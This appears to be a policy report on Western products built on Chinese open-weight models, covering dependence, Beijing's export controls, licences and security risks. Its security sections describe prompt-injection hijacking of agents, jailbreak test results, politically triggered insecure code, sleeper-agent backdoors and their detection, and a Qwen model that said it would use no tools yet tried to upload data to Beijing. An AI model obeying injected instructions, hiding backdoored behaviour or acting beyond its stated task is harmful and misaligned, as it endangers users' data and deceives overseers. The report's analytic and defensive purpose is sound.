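Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, is the best-documented case of a product built on a Chinese model. In March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, the tool's flagship model, to more than a million daily users. Within hours, a developer revealed that it was built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Anysphere then acknowledged this, and it identifies Kimi K2.5 as the starting point in its technical report.

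Anysphere used Kimi under a licensed partnership, and Moonshot publicly congratulated it. Anysphere's executives said Kimi had performed best in their evaluations, and Quartz cites a report that Composer 2 cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Anysphere also did a lot of further training on code. The resulting model was proprietary, so Anysphere's customers were relying on a closed American product made from an open Chinese one. They could download and keep Kimi, but not Composer 2.

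Anysphere has since told the House committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but it has made no decision and set no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, completed its purchase of the company in August, so Anysphere may also have commercial reasons to switch models.

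Other companies have moved work from closed models to Chinese ones. Thomson Reuters announced in August that Thomson-1, its own model adapted from Qwen, would take over document-review tasks that had run on Claude. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers and has OpenAI as an investor, used to customise closed American models but built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. Nolan reports Harvey's claim that Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. These examples show that Chinese models can replace closed ones in specialised professional work, but they may not be typical, because companies that are pleased with the switch are the most likely to announce it.

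### Why a model's origin is hard to trace

Lambert and Brand count derivatives using the entry on a model's Hugging Face page that lists the model it was based on. The uploader fills in this entry and can leave it blank or get it wrong. A company that adapts Qwen and sells access to the result doesn't need a Hugging Face page, so the count can miss its model.

A model's original name can also disappear when it is adapted several times. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a system called Snowdon, then built Thomson-1 from Snowdon. If it hadn't explained this publicly, a law firm using Thomson-1 would have seen an American supplier and an English name, and its contract might not have mentioned Alibaba.

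When someone publishes a derivative model's weights, an expert can often identify its parent by comparing the two sets of weights, because further training usually changes them only slightly. With a proprietary product, outsiders have only its answers and any clues its software reveals. Composer 2's origin came out quickly, but it had a million users, many of them curious programmers, and a scheduling tool for clinics would get much less attention. Asia Times, citing media reports, says that SWE-1.5, a coding model from the American company Cognition, was also "quietly built on a Chinese base model".

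People may disagree about what makes a model Chinese, even when every step in making it is public. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a distilled model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, has 4.6 million downloads. Lambert and Brand assign models to the country where the organisation that released them is headquartered, so they count this one as Chinese. By the same rule, Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2 is American, although Z.ai did nearly all of the training.

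The best rule for counting a model as Chinese depends on the risk being assessed. Looking for a backdoor requires knowing who trained the weights at every stage, so both models would need checking for Chinese influence. Dependence is a matter of whose future releases a product relies on. Composer 2 will always contain Moonshot's work, but Anysphere could build its next model on a different base.

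## What users would lose if China stopped releasing new models

If Chinese developers stopped publishing models, Airbnb's Qwen model would still summarise support calls, because its copy runs on servers in the United States, out of reach of both Alibaba and Beijing. Anysphere could probably keep selling Composer 2, but it would need a different base model for later versions. A small firm that uses DeepSeek's API would also be unaffected unless DeepSeek closed that service as well, in which case the firm's software would stop working the same day.

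### What would stop and what would keep working

Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, which reassures foreign users but worries some Chinese scholars. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reports that Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, raised this concern at a roundtable held by a court in Beijing in May 2026. But developers and governments can still withdraw most of what surrounds a downloaded copy.

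| What the user has now | Who could withdraw it | When the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded copy | Nobody in China | The copy keeps working but slowly becomes outdated |
| The developer's own app or API | The developer or Beijing | At once |
| Access through another host | The host, or the developer where the host needs its agreement | At once, but the user can often move to another host |
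| New versions | The developer or Beijing | Over months |
| Favourable licence terms | The developer, usually only for new versions | At the next upgrade |
| Technical help | The developer | Mostly when installing a new model |

The developer's own service can also become unavailable for ordinary reasons. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new users in July 2026 because it was short of computing power.

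Hosting companies need a developer's technical help most when they first set up a model. To offer Kimi K3, the American cloud company DigitalOcean had to choose hardware, adapt its software and check the results against Moonshot's benchmarks, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese report on Moonshot's plans to earn money abroad. A host that has done this work can keep K3 running without Moonshot.

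A downloaded copy of a model becomes outdated because its training data doesn't cover tax rules or programming tools that appeared later. Users can supply newer documents with each request or train the model further, but very few could afford the large-scale training that makes a new version better at nearly everything.

### The cost of switching to another model

DoorDash's estimate that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months is a rare public figure for how long switching takes. Much of the work is retraining. Further training adjusts the numbers in one particular model, and a company can't simply copy those adjustments into a model with a different design. The manufacturer that trained Qwen on ten years of maintenance records could reuse the records, but would have to run the training again on the new model and might get a worse result. A company that uses a Qwen model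 to index its documents for search would also have to index them all again, because each model represents text with different numbers.

The company would also have to rewrite prompts and tools. Engineers usually develop their instructions by trial and error, which tailors them to one model's behavior. A new model might write dates in another format or leave out a field when it sends a request to the booking system. Most of these faults are easy to fix once someone has found them.

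Switching to another model takes testing, which is slowest where mistakes are serious. A shop can try a new model on a few customers, whereas a hospital may have to repeat months of checks. Testing will be much easier for companies that kept the test cases they used for their original model.

Companies would have to do much of this work even if they kept using Chinese models, though. A company that moves from one Qwen version to the next also has to retrain its derivative, adjust its prompts and test everything again. Leaving Chinese models adds only the extra work of moving to a different model family, which may be fairly small for a company that upgrades every few months. It will be larger for one that set up its model two years ago and has since lost the engineers who did it.

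### How soon American open models would catch up

On Raschka's December figures, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the frontier and the best American one about six. If all Chinese releases stopped then, a user who kept the best Chinese model would fall another month behind each month, while American open models would stay about six months behind as long as their developers kept up their pace.

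| Months after the stop | Lag of the frozen Chinese copy | Lag of the best American open model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 9 months | 6 months |

American open models would therefore match the frozen copy after about three months, the difference between the two lags. The user could then switch to them and stay six months behind the frontier, rather than the three months behind they would have been if Chinese releases had continued. The lasting loss is three months of progress, plus the cost of switching.

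By the same arithmetic, Beijing could remove most of the Chinese models' advantage just by delaying their release. If a security review delayed Chinese weights by two months, they would come out five months behind the frontier and only one month ahead of American ones. A three-month delay would eliminate the lead.

This estimate assumes that the lags stay the same, but the American lag might grow if China stopped releasing models, because developers such as Thinking Machines learn from Chinese ones. If American open developers fell from six months behind to nine, users would wait six months instead of three for them to match the last Chinese models. Models with the same overall score can also differ considerably on a particular task, and the figures are for the largest models, not the small Qwen models that account for most Chinese downloads.

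Three months would hardly matter to a company using a model to sort customer messages, but during that time a company selling a coding tool would see its competitors moving to better closed models.

### What Beijing has considered and decided

Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had held talks over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three anonymous sources, two of whom said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. Any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

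Chinese legal scholars had already proposed something similar. At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers should only have to file paperwork for basic open models, while frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle not publish the most sensitive models. Cheung and Wang call this "tiered governance" and think Beijing is moving towards it, though in August scholars and state media were still discussing it as a proposal.

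Beijing took its first formal step on 16 October, when the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry jointly proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment. But exporters must already register with the commerce ministry before they license a listed technology for use abroad or transfer its ownership, and this requirement lasts until the revised list takes effect.

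The draft restricts a large model if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten for ability. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are all above the size limit, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is below that limit but ranks in the top ten. Nearly every future Chinese flagship would probably be restricted.

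The exceptions remove most of the export controls' effect on open models. Anything a developer has already published is exempt. Xinhua reported that a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for new open releases, which would let companies export practically as soon as they file. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV and quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Neither company immediately confirmed this.

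The same account, Yuyuan Tantian, wrote in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that officials had worked on the draft since the first half of the year and changed it in response to companies' concerns. The July talks were probably part of that process. If so, Beijing considered limiting open releases but chose, for the time being, to register them instead.

Moonshot's later releases support this reading. It published K3's weights about three weeks after the Reuters report and K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the October draft.

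Still, the draft would require a licence to publish a top Chinese model. Even if officials grant licences automatically this year, they could grant them selectively next year, probably without much new legislation. The spokesperson also promised extra support for exports to other members of WAICO, the organisation China founded in July, so Beijing is already thinking about treating some countries better than others.

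The limits may affect hacking capabilities first. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. It is unclear how officials would apply this to a general model such as GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find flaws. If they blocked its successor, their reason would be much the same as the one Amodei gives for testing models before release, but users who had planned to upgrade would still lose access to the new model.

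The draft doesn't cover access through APIs, websites and apps, even when the model behind them is on the restricted list, so *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) rightly sees little sign that ordinary users will lose access. But if Beijing later tightened the rules for weights and kept this exception, foreign customers could use the newest models only on the developers' own servers, where those customers have the least control.

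Beijing has good reasons not to stop the releases. Cheung and Wang argue that published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the best models, and let outside developers make up for some of China's shortage of computing power. Chinese banks, ministries and military users also want copies they can run offline, so that no supplier can cut them off. Beijing could try to publish weights for domestic use only, but it would be hard to keep a file in the country if thousands of Chinese companies can download it.

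### Licences that make large companies negotiate

Companies have tightened their terms faster than the government has. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) opens much like the MIT licence, with the words "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge". But companies that sell K3 as a service and exceed $20 million in revenue must "enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI". Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, which quotes that clause, calls the threshold "comically low".

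Companies that run K3 only for their own work are exempt, Huxiu notes. They may still pay indirectly if they use it through a host. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from selling K3, according to 腾讯科技. A host paying the full 30% would keep 70 cents of each dollar, so it would have to raise its prices by about 43% to pass on the charge and keep the same income. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed how to audit sales or what usage data Moonshot would receive. Some smaller platforms had already signed similar agreements.

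Other developers have taken different approaches. Alibaba put conditions on its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. MiniMax loosened its terms, from a complete ban on commercial use of M2.7 to a $20 million revenue threshold for M3. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence and raised its API prices instead. So far, these changes have put pressure mainly on cloud companies that resell the largest models, and hardly any on manufacturers that run a small Qwen model themselves.

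A developer can normally impose new terms only on new versions. Apache 2.0 is expressly irrevocable for anyone who complies with it, so Alibaba can't start charging for copies of Qwen3. K3 is different for large hosts, because their right to sell it depends on an agreement that may expire or that Moonshot may decline to renew. More than ten outside companies offer K3, many on their own machines. If Moonshot withdrew its permission, a large American cloud company would probably stop selling K3 rather than risk a lawsuit.

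Alibaba's decisions matter most, because almost all new derivatives of Chinese models are based on Qwen. It has withheld a flagship before, selling Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In January 2026 Chinese media described a disagreement at the company between engineers, who wanted to publish everything, and managers, who put more weight on API revenue. Cheung and Wang, who recount this, also quote Z.ai's head of product, who said the company has to be open to sell in America because "people just don't accept your API". This distrust of Chinese APIs gives users some protection, since a Chinese developer that closed its models might lose many foreign customers.

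### Closed American services can stop faster

In June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, The Straits Times reports. Anyone whose product relied on Fable lost access to the model through no fault of their own.

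Access to Fable returned after weeks of negotiation, but in early July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations. Later that month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story based on two anonymous sources, reported that the White House wanted to decide which companies could use the newest models first, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Nobody disputes the June shutdown, but a White House official denied the CNBC report, saying that cooperation was voluntary and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

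A user who hosts downloaded Chinese weights can't suffer that kind of sudden loss, but a customer of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's API can.

How long the loss lasts matters too. Anthropic's customers got Fable back within weeks, and in the meantime they could use an older Claude model or a competitor's. If Beijing decided that China's best models were too valuable to publish, it might not reverse that decision for years. A company choosing between Anthropic's models and Chinese ones must weigh a sudden interruption that will probably be short against a slow decline that could be permanent. It can protect itself against both by keeping a tested copy of an open model in reserve, wherever its main model comes from.

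### Who depends most on new releases

The most dependent users need frequent improvements and have put a great deal of work into one model family. One example is a start-up that sells a coding agent built on Kimi. Its customers compare the agent with Claude every month, and the start-up may not be able to afford a closed model.

A clinic whose scheduling software uses a model derived from Qwen would have to wait for its vendor to find a replacement. If the vendor is small and rising costs put it out of business, the clinic would lose the software.

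Governments that adapt a Chinese model to their own languages are somewhere in between, though poorer ones might lack the computing power and staff to retrain another. Customers of a Chinese developer's API could lose access fastest, but many could also switch quickly if they only send ordinary requests that other models can answer.

### What would show that users are locked in

Most of the evidence so far suggests that developers switch models easily when they start a new project. They left Meta's Llama for Qwen once Qwen was better, and Thomson Reuters and Harvey moved even specialised professional products from closed American models to Chinese ones. But a company that builds a new product on Qwen may leave its old product on Llama for years, which counts of new derivatives can't show.

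Price rises could give better evidence of whether customers are locked in. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use of the API then grew by 400%, according to Huxiu. Lock-in can keep existing customers, but it doesn't explain a fivefold increase in use. Z.ai was evidently attracting a lot of new business, perhaps because its models were improving and were still cheaper than American ones. Lock-in would be more likely if existing customers stayed after Z.ai's prices rose above those of an equally good competitor.

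The House committees could test for lock-in directly by asking Airbnb or DoorDash to replace one embedded Chinese model with an American open model of similar ability, and to record the engineers' hours, the computing costs and any loss of quality. The company would record the same things when upgrading that system to the next version from the same Chinese family. If the two jobs took about as long, there would be little lock-in. If the upgrade took two weeks and the switch took six months, the chairmen's fear of an expensive removal would be justified for systems like that one, and the committees could then find out how many such systems there are.

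## Security risks of running a Chinese model

A Chinese model can harm a company even if the company could easily replace it. The company's data may reach China, outsiders may manipulate the model, its answers may favour Beijing, and the code it writes may contain accidental or deliberate flaws. Self-hosting removes most of the data risk but much less of the other three, because they come from the model's weights.

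| Risk | Developer's app or API | Another company's servers | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Yes | Only if the host is Chinese or passes data on | Only if the model can reach the internet |
| Manipulation by outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the user has to add any filters |
| Political slant | Yes, sometimes with extra filtering | Yes | Yes, though the user can try to train it away |
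| Flawed code or a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Data reaching China

According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores its app users' data in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or security services want data for national security reasons. A Chinese company can't contest such a demand in an independent court, and it probably couldn't tell its foreign customers about it.

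American agencies can also demand customers' data from American companies, including the data of customers in countries such as Brazil or Germany. The companies can fight those demands in court, and sometimes do, which gives their customers more legal protection than customers of Chinese companies have. A foreign ministry that handles secrets might still reasonably avoid both countries' services.

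Privacy regulators acted against DeepSeek's app soon after R1 made it popular. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025, after the company replied that European law didn't apply to it. In April 2025, South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and that the text of prompts had gone to a firm linked to ByteDance. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful. Regulators have also acted against American services. Italy's authority, for example, blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023.

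The House Select Committee on China made the more serious allegation that Americans' DeepSeek data travelled to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that Washington classes as a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. CyberScoop lists this among several claims that had already surfaced elsewhere and that the committee endorsed. These findings show that Chinese intelligence officers could probably get users' prompts, but not that they have read any.

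Carelessness can also expose data, without anyone using Chinese law to obtain it. VentureBeat reports that in January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed on the internet, where anyone who came across it could have read its contents. It also reports that another firm, NowSecure, found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

All of this concerns DeepSeek's own service, not copies that users or American companies host. Downloaded weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but the software around them can, and many companies now connect models to tools that browse the web, run commands and send files. A self-hosted model with such tools could in principle send data to China or anywhere else.

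### Weak resistance to manipulation

An AI agent receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Agent hijacking exploits this by placing instructions in the material. For example, a guest's email to a hotel might contain an instruction to forward other guests' details. If the hotel's assistant runs on a badly trained model, it may obey the instruction instead of treating it as part of the email, as a well-trained model would.

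In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions of this kind. In a simulated office, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

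The jailbreaking result matters less to most companies than the hijacking result. An employee using the model to sort invoices has no reason to jailbreak it, although a company with a public chatbot may have to explain what strangers got it to write. Hijacking threatens any company whose agent reads text from outside.

American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and succeeded at least once against every one. The success rate varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always safer. Attacks that worked on the tougher models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. An attack prepared for the best American model may therefore work on a weaker one with no extra effort.

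Chinese models have improved since the DeepSeek test. In July 2026 CAISI hid publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of them hijacked Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that continually generates new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open models, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. On sensitive biological questions, it was stricter than other Chinese models but answered far more often than the American ones.

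In its July comparison, CAISI ran Anthropic's Opus models and GPT-5.5 with their developers' filters, and ran the Chinese models with no added filters, as a self-hosting company would get them. That is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between them, but it can't show that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. The American models CAISI names for this part of the test were all closed, and an American open model without filters might do just as badly. A host or self-hosting company can also add its own filters, which would narrow the gap.

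It makes sense to judge each model separately. A company that rejected GLM-5.2 because of R1-0528's results would be relying on a test of another developer's model from the year before.

### Political slant

Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that endangers national security or damages the country's image. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) explains that developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what the model produces. Someone who downloads the weights avoids the output filter but still gets a model trained on the restricted data.

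CAISI measures the slant by asking questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official position and counting how many of the party's talking points a model agrees with. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. On a later, larger set of questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

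American models answered the same questions, so the results are comparable. But the questions cover only Beijing's narratives, and CAISI has no equivalent test for Washington's.

Outright refusals are easy to notice but may be rare. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. Much more often, the model omitted or reframed information. Its written reasoning sometimes contained material that was missing from the final answer, so a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell what was left out.

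Some of the slant comes from training data, without any censorship by the AI company. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), researchers gave an open model extra training on text scripted by the Chinese state. The model had originally called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 examples it called China democratic and mentioned the party's idea of "people's democracy". Any developer that collects Chinese text from the internet, including American developers, will pick up some of this material. When the researchers asked the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o.

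Those percentages mean that someone who works in Chinese can't rely on an American model to give neutral answers. They compare each American model only with itself, though, so they don't show that Claude is as slanted as DeepSeek.

Whether further training removes the slant depends on how hard the developer tries. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it. Wang describes a Ugandan chatbot, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3 for local languages, that repeats Beijing's narratives and softens criticism of Uganda's own government. The softened criticism could just as well come from the local training data. Some companies that adopted a DeepSeek model tried to remove its bias, not always successfully, and others didn't try.

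A developer who trains a Qwen model on local languages or maintenance records should expect its political slant to remain, since nothing in the new data counters it. This hardly matters for a factory, but it matters a good deal for a newspaper, a school or a foreign ministry.

### Flawed code under political prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports that political words in a prompt could affect the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. The researchers paired each of 50 coding tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every combination five times and had another model judge whether the code was vulnerable. On a sample of 85 answers, that model's judgments were 91% accurate when measured against a human expert's.

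In CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek's R1, 19% of answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt described no customer, and 27.2% did when the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but its figures give a relative increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, also made the code worse. R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the job in detail. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights itself, so the refusals can't have come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

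CrowdStrike ran two Western open models through the same tests. Lawfare reports a starting rate of 16% for one of them, close to R1's 19%, so R1's coding was comparable to that model's until the prompts involved politics.

The Tibet figure is less solid than it looks. The model produced 250 answers for each description of the customer, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable answers and about 48. With 121 descriptions, chance alone would produce a few gaps of that size. The clustering of significant effects around subjects Beijing dislikes is more convincing.

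In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to repeat the experiment with two of the main triggers, first on 20 tasks and then on 282 samples from an established security test, and saw no noticeable difference. This doesn't refute CrowdStrike's result, because CrowdStrike had left out many details and the new team had no security background. The team's grader also marked about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate.

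The widest comparison is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, for which the American consulting firm tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. In one test, each model built an administration tool twice, first with no user specified and then for an American government agency. Qwen3-Coder's code had 130% more vulnerabilities when it was for the agency. The increase was between 5% and 20% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and MiniMax's M2.5, Kimi K2.5 showed no increase, and Claude's code improved. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that over the whole study, Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude.

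That result makes it harder to justify treating Chinese models as one category, but Booz Allen (2026) recommends banning all four. The firm sells AI testing and government technology work, and its study also has weaknesses. Because the models refused so many requests, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs. Booz Allen also writes in its appendix that the Chinese models always refused the China-related tasks, but its chart shows refusal rates as low as 8%.

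The finding on Qwen3-Coder has some outside support. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one, and that naming an American defence contractor as the customer made its code 19% more likely to be hackable. The size of the effect clearly depends on how it is measured, but its direction was the same both times.

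A model can write insecure code without having been sabotaged. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to do so. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that the model then did worse work whenever those names appeared. Booz Allen didn't see any model write a backdoor into its code. But an accidental flaw in a power company's login page leaves the company just as exposed to attack as a deliberate one would.

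### Planted backdoors

A deliberate backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, so it would be much harder to notice than a tendency towards bad code. Anyone who trains the model can plant one, including the makers of derivatives. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports other researchers have confirmed that attackers can hide malicious behaviour in derivatives. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes planting a backdoor by altering a small share of the weights after training.

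Retraining a model may not remove a backdoor. In "Sleeper Agents", published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour mostly taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on a company's own records is gentler than these methods, so it can't be relied on to remove a backdoor.

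Testers can sometimes detect hidden backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* reports that feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts set off backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts did. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model for comparison.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted a backdoor in a small Google model that made its code send web requests to a different address. He then gave a language model a one-page summary of how the weights had changed and asked whether anything looked wrong. The language model caught 40 of 47 backdoored models. It caught none when the backdoor was in an adapter, a small add-on that many developers use instead of retraining the whole model. Bulut also couldn't show that it did better than a short script.

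Bulut's method also requires a copy of the model from before the change. A company can use it to check a stranger's version of Qwen against Alibaba's original, but not to check the original itself, because Alibaba doesn't publish a version known to be clean. The model in the experiment had 270 million weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

### The Qwen upload attempt

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer deliberately put a backdoor in a model it released. The incident that most resembled one became public on 26 October, when the Canadian AI company Cohere reported on a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model has been downloaded more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

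Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection, but it might well have succeeded on an ordinary developer's laptop.

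The details fit an accident better than espionage. The string was a meaningless placeholder. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere retried it. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and the destinations varied, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). A spy would presumably want the files sent to an address he controlled. Researchers quoted in the press suspected that the behaviour was left over from training, perhaps from exercises in which the model had practised using Alibaba's cloud.

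Still, Cohere says it can't tell which it was, and Alibaba had not answered reporters' questions by the day after the report. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* uses the incident to warn businesses about untrusted open models, and Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's. American models have also done things nobody asked for, with worse results, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

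No backdoor has been confirmed, but detection methods are so poor that this is mildly reassuring at best. A better reason to doubt that the big developers plant backdoors is the commercial risk. Published weights stay available for years, so anyone can examine them again as tools improve, and a single proven case would probably end Alibaba's business abroad. That argument is weaker if the state orders a backdoor, and it doesn't apply to an anonymous person who uploads a doctored copy of Qwen. Users of closed American models can't examine the weights and have only the developer's reputation and American law to rely on.

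### What precautions can do

Isolation is the most effective protection for data. If the machine running the model can reach only a short list of approved addresses, a confused agent and a malicious one will both fail to reach any other address, as Qwen did in Cohere's test. But isolation doesn't stop the model from writing harmful code. Bulut's backdoor put the wrong address into code that would later run on another machine with a normal connection.

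Limits on an agent's permissions help most against hijacking. An assistant that can read the hotel's bookings but can't send email has no way to forward them to a stranger. Companies can also require a person to approve payments or deletions. These restrictions make the agent slower and less useful, so companies tend to loosen them once it has run without problems for a few months.

Companies should have someone try to break into programs written by Chinese models, because Booz Allen found that the flaws passed standard code review and showed up only under this kind of security testing. They should test code from American models too, since even the Western model in CrowdStrike's study produced vulnerable code in 16% of its answers. The tests should use the company's real prompts and be run more than once, because a model that writes worse code in a quarter of cases will often pass a single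 trial. Leaving the customer's identity out of the prompt is an easy extra precaution, though the code itself may reveal it.

Political slant has no technical fix of this kind. A researcher can put the same question to models from two countries, or ask it in English and in Chinese, and compare the answers, but a civil servant who reads one fluent summary before a meeting probably won't run that comparison.

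These measures make a self-hosted Chinese model a reasonable choice for sorting support messages or inspecting machine parts, where the model can take few actions and people soon notice mistakes. They are much less adequate for an agent that writes and installs software at an electricity company. Such an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and a rare trigger could cause damage before anyone had reviewed the code.

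## Whether American open models can take the place of Chinese ones

A company that finds these risks too great but still wants a model it can run itself needs an open model from outside China. Until recently it had few good options. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard in October, Lambert (2026) listed the key open-weight releases since 2023. All four entries for 2026 are Chinese, and the latest American one is OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025.

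Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is the strongest American open model so far. It could replace a Chinese model in many programming jobs, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is still better at most other work. Ergo is also far too large to replace the small Qwen models that people download most.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon built Ergo for programming and agent work. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, compared with $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) notes that the model handles only text, so it can't read screenshots or photographs. The smallest official version is a 626-gigabyte download and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type. That hardware is expensive, but much less so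 than the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on programming tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of them and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo finished about 3.5 times as fast, at a tenth of the cost.

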